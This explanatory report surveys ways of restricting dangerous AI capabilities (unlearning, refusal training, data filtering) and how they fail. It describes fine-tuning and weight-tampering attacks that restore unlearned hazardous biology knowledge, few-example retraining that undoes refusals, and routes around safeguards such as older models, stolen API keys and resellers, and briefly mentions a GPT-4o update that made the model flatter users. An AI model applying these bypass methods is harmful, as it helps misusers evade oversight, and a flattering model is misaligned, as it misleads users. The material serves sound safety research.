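In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this test on eight unlearning methods, using Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. They measured hazardous biology knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 0.25, and general knowledge with MMLU, a broader test. They then attacked each model with adversarial prompts, and separately by tampering with its weights or activations. The table gives results for the original model and three of the methods.

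| Model | WMDP-Bio | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.12 |

RMU lowers the biology score by 0.44, almost to the level of guessing, but the strongest tampering attack then raises it by 0.31, about 70% of the loss. With ELM, the attack restores all of the lost score. TAR resists tampering best, but it leaves the model barely able to hold a conversation, so its resistance isn't very useful.

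The fine-tuning attacks also needed little training. Each used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the biology score by more than 25 percentage points.

The attackers used so few examples that they are unlikely to have taught the model its biology again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to rule out that explanation. They had a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. The model couldn't work out the rest from the facts it was retrained on, so any improvement on the remaining fifth had to come from information still in the weights.

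Their measure was the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Both accuracies are for the facts left out of the retraining. For information learned in the original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method that left the model's other abilities mostly intact. Facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning were easier to remove. Some unlearning studies test their methods on facts of that kind, so their results probably overstate how well the methods work.

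Newer methods reduce relearning but do not prevent it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that, among models with equally effective initial unlearning, those trained with its technique consistently regain less. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) is more discouraging. Some of the well-known methods it covers slowed relearning under certain training settings, but none prevented it when the researchers tried a wide enough range of settings.

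### Training a fresh model on the unlearned one's answers

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) shows why a model's good behaviour is poor evidence that it has forgotten a capability. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched those of the English-only model almost perfectly in both languages. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

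A third model started from random weights and was trained only to imitate the English-only model's outputs. It then learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. Imitation had transferred the behaviour to the new weights without the hidden ability, which remained in the old ones.

This suggests a practical recipe: unlearn first, then train a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs. Training from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights only partly before repairing them:

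θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

Here θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the noise level, and α sets how much of the old model to overwrite, from none at 0 to all at 1. A higher α slowed relearning but required more computing power for the repair. At its strongest, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computing power. The method also required labels on only 0.01% of the training data.

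Those results come from toy problems, such as removing Korean or multiplication from very small models. When applied to hazardous knowledge in Google's Gemma 2 2B, the method slowed relearning but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88%, and rival methods achieved a similar balance between the two. Lee and colleagues attribute this to insufficient repair, since they retrained on the equivalent of only 0.015% of the original training data. They may be right, but confirming it would require spending far more on a larger model.

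Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, train a model so that text on the forbidden topic updates only a reserved part of it, then set that part to zero to remove the capability. A small model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain its lost ability, the same as after strict data filtering, compared with 13 million after RMU. The method slowed general training by about 6%. It has to be in place before training begins, so it can't help a developer that has already released its model.

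### Retraining through the developer's own service

Several companies that keep their weights private have let customers fine-tune a private copy of a model. The customer uploads examples and the developer does the training on its own servers, so people could retrain a model without stealing its weights. Che and colleagues recount that, in 2023, researchers showed that as few as ten examples could undo GPT-3.5's refusals. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo and customers' fine-tuned versions of it for shutdown in October 2026, but it was typical of its time. A small amount of customer training could substantially weaken a closed model's refusals, sometimes without the customer intending it.

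A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) calls such services "fundamentally at odds" with the guardrails in the original models. This is fair, because the developer is selling the means to change behaviour it worked to instil.

Providers now check fine-tuning jobs. On its Azure cloud, Microsoft screens the uploaded data, stops the job if it finds too much harmful content, and tests the finished model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI also tests customers' models, though not always consistently. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on its developer forum, a customer complains that a model failed the company's safety tests after training on data that had previously passed. A reply says OpenAI had since rolled out an update to stop this happening again.

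Deliberate attacks are harder to catch because the training data can look harmless. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs. The agent detected 56.2% of malicious jobs, including some that content screening and safety tests had missed, and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. This is useful, but an attacker with several accounts could still expect to get a job through.

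OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used fine-tuning were barred from starting in May 2026, and the remaining active customers won't be able to create new jobs from 6 January 2027. The page doesn't describe this as a safety measure, but it will remove one way of retraining OpenAI's closed models.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

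A developer that publishes a model's weights can't audit how others fine-tune it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tried to find out what a capable attacker could turn it into. The researchers assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system.

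They trained one version on biology tasks with web browsing and another on puzzles from hacking competitions. They compared both versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it.

The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek's model with browsing.

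Training the model on hacking improved its hacking ability very little. It stayed below o3 on every test and failed all the exercises in simulated networks unless it received hints. It often managed its time badly or gave up on promising approaches, and more hacking practice did little to fix these general weaknesses.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its framework treats a model as significantly increasing the risk of severe harm. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. The researchers thought the release might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models without substantially advancing them, and OpenAI published the weights.

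If anything, the comparison overstated the danger of gpt-oss relative to other open models, because nobody had given those models the same harmful training. But the researchers had limited data and simple tools, and they didn't try restoring the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The result also covers only what was possible at the time of testing, and people can keep adding better tools to these weights for years.

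Wallace and colleagues also caution against judging a release only by what it adds to existing models, because a series of releases could each add little but together bring open models to a dangerous level. They recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

The release was justified because OpenAI found that gpt-oss wasn't dangerous enough to withhold, even with its refusals removed. OpenAI couldn't make that argument for GPT-6 Astra, which it judged "Critical" for cybersecurity thirteen months later. If it published Astra's weights, the refusals would be one of the few remaining obstacles to misuse, and its own researchers have shown that they are easy to remove.

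### What a retrain costs after launch

Developers rarely publish how long it takes to retrain a released model. A round of refusal training or simple unlearning probably takes days to weeks, much of it for testing. The training itself can be short, since Che and colleagues used at most 1,600 passages on the forbidden topic and as many ordinary ones. Rebuilding a large model with the method of Lee and colleagues would take closer to the months needed to train a new base model.

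The old version of a model can stay in service after the new one is finished. OpenAI normally gives customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, though it can act faster for safety reasons. Customers' fine-tuned models also stay in service until OpenAI retires the base model. Each has its own weights, so training a newer version to refuse wouldn't change them. Unless the developer is willing to break its customers' software, the dangerous version may stay available for months, and a gate will have to cover it until it is retired.

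Retraining can also damage the model, as happened when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users. The damage from unlearning tends to affect material closely related to the target. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) tested 12 methods by measuring perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. It measured perplexity on the forbidden material, on related material that the model should keep, and on general text.

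After unlearning with RMU, a Llama model's perplexity rose about ten-thousandfold on the forbidden biology and cybersecurity text and about a hundredfold on related text in those fields, but didn't change on general text. A developer that checked only general text would therefore have missed serious damage to knowledge it meant to keep. Three other methods did too little, barely changing the model.

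Developers of the largest models have been cautious about unlearning. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say that removing a dangerous capability entirely would be ideal, but that it has "remained elusive technically" and might harm good uses too much to be practical. According to ITPro, Anthropic experimented with reducing Claude Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training, but also gave the model safeguards that detect and block high-risk requests.

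### When it strengthens a gate

Retraining helps most when the developer keeps the weights and customers can't fine-tune them. An attacker then has only prompts, which recovered far less of the unlearned knowledge than tampering did. The best prompt attack on the RMU model raised its biology score from 0.26 to 0.34, while tampering raised it to 0.57. Unlearning might therefore be worth having in a hosted model even if it would be nearly useless in one with published weights, provided the damage to related knowledge is tolerable. It still wouldn't be a guarantee, since Deeb and Roger cite hand-crafted jailbreaks that got information out of RMU models.

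Training can also make a restriction harder to bypass than the same restriction in a system prompt. *DUET* (2026) tested a model that was meant to stop answering questions about Harry Potter. With an instruction in the prompt, the model scored 4.52 on those questions, but a simple adversarial prompt raised the score to 37.62, close to the untreated model's 39.99. With the same behaviour trained into the weights, the score was 5.98 before the attack and 7.27 after it. An operator that has added an emergency instruction to the prompt can use this kind of training to replace it.

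Refusal training gives a hosted service a second defence in addition to its classifiers, and it covers any surface where someone has forgotten to turn the classifiers on. If the same jailbreak tends to get past both, the two together are little better than the stronger one alone, so the operator should test attacks on the complete system as well as on each part. Refusals alone are a weak defence against a severe danger, since most of the machine-written attacks in Anthropic's 2025 tests got past them.

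Once other people can retrain a model, refusal training mostly affects how it behaves by default. That has some value, because many people will use an open-weight model as released and won't look for an altered copy, but it won't stop someone who wants a weapon. A developer that plans to publish its weights, or thinks they might be stolen, should judge the danger as though the refusals were already gone, and should count only the effects of unlearning that survive a serious attempt to reverse it. Leaving the dangerous material out of the original training holds up better against retraining, but a developer can do this only for its next model, not the one already in use.

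## Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

When a developer filters a dangerous subject out of the training data, someone who later gets hold of the weights has little to recover. Developers of biological models, which work with genetic sequences or proteins instead of text, already rely on this. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi out of the training data for Evo 2, and a large set of viral proteins out of the data for ESM3-open.

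*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) noted that several companies that build large language models had also mentioned filtering their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. The group therefore built its own filter and published the method, the models and the results. (Kyle O'Brien, the lead author, is not the O'Brien of *Deployment corrections*.)

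### Building and testing a filter

The first step is to define the topic to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues wanted models without knowledge useful for making a biological weapon. Collecting dangerous text would itself have been hazardous, so they used the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio as a proxy. WMDP-Bio is the multiple-choice test that Che and colleagues had used to measure unlearning, and its questions are harmless but closely related to weapons work. The test comes with 24,453 scientific documents, which O'Brien's team used as examples of text to filter out.

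The second step is to screen the training data, which contains hundreds of millions of documents. A language model read the example documents and listed key terms, such as "pathogen". Software then kept every training document that contained fewer than two of those terms. This cleared about 92% of the documents with very little computation.

A word list can't separate a virology manual from a newspaper story about flu, so the researchers also trained a classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents to judge whatever the list flagged. Running the whole filter took a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training a model.

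The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from unfiltered data. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and discarded about 5% of the documents there.

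The last step is to test whether the model lacks the dangerous ability and still has the abilities it should have kept. Ignorance is hard to measure because a model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly without knowing the material. Always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

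The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version. They scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, but not as low as models treated with circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's processing of forbidden text. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no overall loss outside biology.

### Harmful text caught, good text lost

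Two numbers describe how good a filter is:

recall = harmful documents removed / all harmful documents

precision = harmful documents removed / all documents removed

Shilov and colleagues put the *Deep Ignorance* filter at 98% recall and 44% precision. At those rates, if a collection contained 1,000 harmful documents, the filter would remove 980 of them, miss 20, and also remove about 1,250 harmless documents. A more lenient threshold would keep more of the harmless documents but let more of the harmful ones through.

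The trade-off resembles the one for classifiers that screen users' requests, but the mistakes have different effects. If a request classifier blocks a chemist's harmless question, the chemist notices and may complain. But nobody sees a refusal when a training filter discards a harmless article on crop disease. The loss leaves a small gap in the model's knowledge, perhaps one that standard tests don't detect. Unlike a missed request, a dangerous document that the filter misses can affect the weights that every user shares.

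In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how much labelling mistakes matter by flipping some of their classifier's labels. When the classifier was fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Developers with a poor classifier can compensate by removing far more text, since a large enough model can learn the ordinary subject from what remains. This takes more computing power, and in these experiments the most aggressive filters also made the models somewhat worse at everything else.

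### Retraining a filtered model

The attacks that restored unlearned biology knowledge in tests by Che and colleagues needed at most 16 training steps. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues gave their attacker up to 10,000. They trained the filtered models on the documents that had defined the forbidden topic, in two passes totaling about 300 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models protected only by circuit breaking or similar fine-tuning.

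Filtering also remained effective after harmless retraining. Companies often fine-tune an open-weight model on their own documents, which can accidentally remove its safeguards. After further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, the models protected by circuit breaking quickly regained their biology knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

Ten thousand steps still takes little computing power. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would probably cost a few hundred dollars at most to rent. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands, but they think getting the text would be harder. The WMDP documents and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly hazardous material would need scarcer expertise. If they are right, filtering is a serious barrier to a lone amateur, but a well-funded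 laboratory or a government could probably get past it.

The group also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the training data. It had another model rewrite the forbidden documents to include errors, on the theory that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. This mostly failed, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess.

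#### When the prompt contains the missing facts

A model trained on filtered data can still use information given in its prompt. To show this, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, choosing ones that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A user could paste in such a passage, or a model with web search could find it.

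O'Brien, Casper and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the passage can read it without the model's help, so the uplift may be small. This is convincing for a fact stated plainly on one page. It is less reassuring if a capable model can gather fifty papers, identify where they conflict and turn them into a plan, an ability the experiment didn't test.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who first retrained the model and then supplied the abstract.

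### Filtering single words instead of whole documents

Useful information often appears in documents about something else. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages and found that it had learned some basic French from phrases scattered through them. A filter that works on whole documents must either discard many such pages or let the phrases through.

Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology. To label the tokens, they used a tool that breaks down another model's activations into recognisable concepts. They marked tokens that strongly activated at least two medical concepts, along with related tokens beside them. They then trained a small classifier on these labels. The classifier needed the text on both sides of each token because a word such as "virus" could be about medicine or computer security.

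They tried two ways of withholding the medical tokens. In one, the model could read them as context but training never rewarded it for predicting them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaced them. The researchers measured the effect as a slowdown in training:

slowdown = C / C₀(L)

C is the computing power spent on the filtered model, L is its loss on medical text (higher means worse prediction), and C₀(L) is the computing power an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 when the filter removed whole documents and over 7,000 when it replaced single tokens. The token-filtered model had therefore learned as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. It scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Its performance fell slightly in biology and not at all in other subjects.

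To estimate how much work retraining would take an attacker, which the figure of 7,000 doesn't measure, Rathi and Radford counted the medical text that each model needed to catch up with the unfiltered one. Token filtering with placeholders required 13 times as much text as RMU, the unlearning method. Document filtering required only 1.5 times as much as RMU, a far smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* reports. The two experiments used different subjects, model sizes and measures of recovery, so it is hard to say which result would hold for a commercial model.

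In these tests, token filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse medical requests, despite the worry that a model might need to know a subject to recognise requests it should refuse. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model with placeholders refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and ordinary requests only slightly more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

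### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

Shilov and colleagues confine unwanted knowledge to a reserved part of the model and then delete it. Their method tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does.

They demonstrated this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn Spanish from all of it. After the researchers deleted the reserved parameters, the remaining model had about as much Spanish ability as an ordinary model would gain from fewer than one million tokens. The labelled Spanish had already shaped the reserved parameters, and the unlabelled Spanish then mostly updated the same ones. The leak into the rest of the model also shrank as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million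 parameters.

The biology experiment used models trained on Wikipedia. The model with reserved parameters was as hard to retrain as one trained on strictly filtered data, but it kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects, because the strict filter had discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well as biology. A model trained with a looser filter, which discarded only biology articles, was slightly easier to retrain.

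### How far the results reach

| Method | Largest model tested | Subject removed | Resistance to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents (*Deep Ignorance*) | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology close to weapons work | Over 10 times that of safeguards added after training |
| Filtering tokens | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 13 times that of RMU |
| Deletable parameters | 254 million | Biology in Wikipedia | 7 times that of RMU |

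Leading models are far larger than those in the table. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the largest model tested. The three experiments measured how well models answered test questions or predicted text. None tested whether a model could help someone carry out a dangerous task.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced the unwanted knowledge more in larger models, which is encouraging so far, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a handful supplied by a search tool. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises the related possibility that a model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless material that any filter would let through. Training models at the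 sizes where this might happen costs far more than academic groups can usually spend, so the evidence will probably have to come from AI companies.

*DETER* (2026) examines whether a developer could use the discarded text during the original training to make the model harder to retrain on the same subject later.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried removing dangerous material from the training data of a model near the frontier, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. Refusals had offered little protection in the model's predecessor, K3. When the UK AI Security Institute and the US government's testers at CAISI examined K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

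Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed its new model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on. The company traced this to security-related text in the general data for mid-training (a stage between a model's original training and its final tuning) and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

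The removal apparently didn't cover the original training data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned about security. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, the models were not trained on the filtered-out documents at any stage.

Moonshot measured the result with a test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has to write an attack that lets it run code of its choosing. A version trained without removing the material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model succeeded on 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores on the same test of 33.3% for K3 and 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open model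 from Moonshot's Chinese rival DeepSeek.

The new training would have added about 57 percentage points to K3's score, and removing the security data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or roughly a sixth. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, which might matter to an attacker with only one target. But an attacker who can choose among many flaws still has a tool that works about four times out of five.

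Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison with and without the removal, which developers rarely do. However, the test is internal, so outsiders can't repeat it, and Maier notes that they can't check the comparison with closed models either. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to restore the lost skill since the weights came out in November. OpenAI ran that kind of test on gpt-oss before release, when Wallace and colleagues trained the model to be as dangerous as they could. For K3.1 Pro, the 90.5% score gives a rough idea of what an attacker might recover by putting the security tasks back, and better tasks might yield more.

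In December, the UK AI Security Institute's independent evaluation, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. The institute had no unfiltered version for comparison, so it couldn't measure how much the removal achieved. But its results show that anyone could now download hacking ability similar to what Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders in June.

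Moonshot's defence is that K3.1 Pro doesn't extend the frontier, because it is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But a closed model can be public while classifiers restrict its hacking ability, as with Claude Fable 5. Publishing the weights of a slightly less capable model can therefore give attackers more hacking ability than they had before.

The company also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that seldom gets a security review. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, goes further, arguing that restrictions make everyone less safe because defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack. If Saxe is right, Moonshot's removal did some harm by making the model worse for defenders too. Saxe also points out that attackers can strip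 an open model's safety training and train it further on hacking, which is a reason to expect little from such a partial removal.

### Why facts are easier to leave out than skills

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents. If only a few hundred virology papers report a result, a model that has never seen them can't easily deduce it, however well it reasons. A developer can find and remove those papers while leaving nearly everything else intact.

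Finding a software flaw depends much less on any particular document. The model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it will handle unexpected input, then test an idea and revise it when it fails. Programmers do the same things when they debug. Even if a developer removed every article about hacking, the model would still learn most of this from ordinary code. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove so much code that the model could no longer program.

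Moonshot's result fits this explanation, since most of the gain in hacking skill remained without the security data. So does OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, where extra hacking practice helped little because the model's main weaknesses were general ones. A model that overcomes those weaknesses will probably get better at hacking even if no one intends it. Neither case is conclusive. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

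Biology also has skills of this kind, such as planning an experiment or working out why one failed. These draw on general scientific reasoning, which filtering out virology papers won't remove. Filtering could still make a weapon harder to build by keeping the specific facts out of the model, provided the user can't supply them.

Filtering also works poorly against bad tendencies. *Deep Ignorance* discusses two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour than models trained with it. A model can be abusive without any rare knowledge, and it may need some abusive text in its training data to recognise abuse.

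### Models already in use, and users with good reasons

Filtering the training data can't remove a dangerous ability discovered after launch, because the model's weights already reflect the material. The developer has to train a new base model on filtered data and gate the old one in the meantime. A developer in a hurry may instead filter only the later training stages of a new version, as Moonshot did, which is faster but leaves in place whatever the base model learned.

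Filtering also withholds the capability from every user. A gate can block a stranger and still allow access to a vaccine laboratory that has passed an identity check, but a model that never learned virology can't help either of them. The loss may be acceptable if few people need the material and they have other sources. It is much greater in cybersecurity, where defenders routinely need the same skills as attackers.

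Developers could reduce this drawback by keeping two versions of a model. Shilov and colleagues' method produces both from a single training run, because the developer can save a copy before deleting the reserved parameters. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users, and they expect that a developer could train the missing subject back in without starting from scratch. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues propose making use of the main weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use facts that appear in its prompt. An operator could connect the model to a database of sensitive research only when a vetted user is logged in.

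The database keeps the sensitive facts out of the weights, so a thief who copied the model would not get them. A second, fully capable model would need the same vetting and classifiers as any other dangerous model, and a thief who copied its weights would get the dangerous capabilities.

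## Reaching the model without passing the limit: APIs, stolen accounts, leaked weights and copied outputs

A gate works only on requests that go through it. Someone who wants a restricted capability can look for a product where the operator hasn't installed the gate, use another person's account, run a copy of the weights, or train a new model on the original's answers. All of these routes can work without a jailbreak, and each tends to leave the operator with less control than the one before.

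### Older models and other surfaces

When Claude Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026 with strict cybersecurity classifiers, a customer whose request they blocked could send it to an older Anthropic model instead. The company was still selling the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6, which it said in a note under a chart "does not have blocking cyber safeguards". Anthropic had started testing such safeguards in April on the next version, Opus 4.7. It wanted to try them on a less capable model before releasing anything like Mythos widely, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*.

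The customer would get a weaker tool, since even Opus 4.8, two versions later, was far worse than Mythos 5 at attacking Firefox. But models of this class are already useful to criminals and spies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group with apparent links to Russian state espionage had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

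Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos in that period. This is weaker evidence for the models' safeguards than it seems, because Fable was on sale for only about two of the nine months, and the company could only count attacks it noticed.

Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu, a Chinese AI company known abroad as Z.ai, set out to collect answers to hacking problems from leading American models to train its own model on. It tried Anthropic's Fable first, but gave up because the classifiers degraded the results. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees move to Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. They used Opus 4.6 mostly to grade the other model's answers. Fable's gate had worked, but Zhipu could still get some of what it wanted from an older Anthropic product.

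Opus 4.6 is still available. Anthropic lists it as an active "legacy" model that it won't retire before 5 February 2027, and Google Cloud sells it with the same earliest retirement date. The safeguards may have changed since June. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes automatic blocking on "Claude Opus and Sonnet models", which could include Opus 4.6. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced that it closed this gap, so it may still be open.

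A developer in this position can retire the old model early or put a classifier in front of it. Retirement can be fairly quick. The dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* show that customers had about two months to move off Claude Sonnet 4. Adding a classifier breaks less of customers' software, but it will wrongly flag some requests from customers who had no trouble before, and the developer has to train a new probe if it wants the two-stage design that uses less compute. The classifier also has to cover everywhere the model is sold. A company can easily miss a place, as X did when it left the "edit image" button open on its own website.

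### Stolen and resold accounts

Companies that use a model through an API identify themselves with a key, a long password that their software sends with every request. Anyone who obtains the key looks like that company to the operator.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over the abuse of such credentials. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four of the main defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and calls the group Storm-2139. Customers had accidentally exposed their login details, and the group used them to get into accounts with several AI services, including Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Some members built tools for abusing the services, while others adapted the tools and sold access, often at several price levels. Buyers also received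 instructions for making prohibited content, including sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented. CyberScoop reported that users made thousands of images that broke the services' rules.

Account checks couldn't stop people using stolen credentials, because each request appeared to come from a legitimate business. The content filters still applied, and in its amended complaint Microsoft (2025) accuses the defendants of using custom-designed software as well as the stolen credentials. Microsoft doesn't say what the buyers paid. Someone emailed its lawyers claiming that one relay had more than 3,500 users, but several such emails came from suspected members of the group trying to blame one another.

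Microsoft could respond because it was still running the models. An operator can cancel a stolen key and repair a filter without the thief's cooperation. The court also let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. Some members then turned on each other, and others posted the personal details of Microsoft's lawyers online.

Stolen keys can also support more serious crimes. Anthropic describes hackers, suspected affiliates of a data-theft group called ShinyHunters, who took AI keys during several break-ins and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Three weeks is a long time for an intruder with AI agents; in another break-in, the same operators went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

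#### Customers who don't know whose model they are using

Resellers make it even harder to know who is behind a request. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but services there resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, Moonshot used 5,380 such accounts to forward some of its own customers' requests to Claude, and showed those customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi models. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests.

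One of those customers, probably someone affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Anthropic's rules prohibited that user from having an account, but the rules couldn't deter someone who thought they were using Kimi. Any classifier that Anthropic ran on these requests would still have worked, since its output depends only on the text. Account-based signals, such as an approved employer or a history of suspicious questions, would have described the reseller instead of the user.

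#### Mythos Preview on its first day

Vetted access depends more heavily on accounts, because the operator removes other safeguards once it has approved a user. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies. On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private Discord group also got access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly kept using the model for the next two weeks, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story came out.

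Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. "Leaked" is slightly misleading here, because the reports describe people using a hosted model and do not mention anyone copying the weights. Anthropic could still shut the group out once it found them.

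David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a breach "was bound to happen", since thousands of employees at the approved companies probably had access. He also concluded that if a random online group could get in, China must have too. His claim about China is a guess, but he is right that a breach becomes more likely as more people have access. No one has reported that the group needed much money or effort to break in, and it gained a capability that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell to the public.

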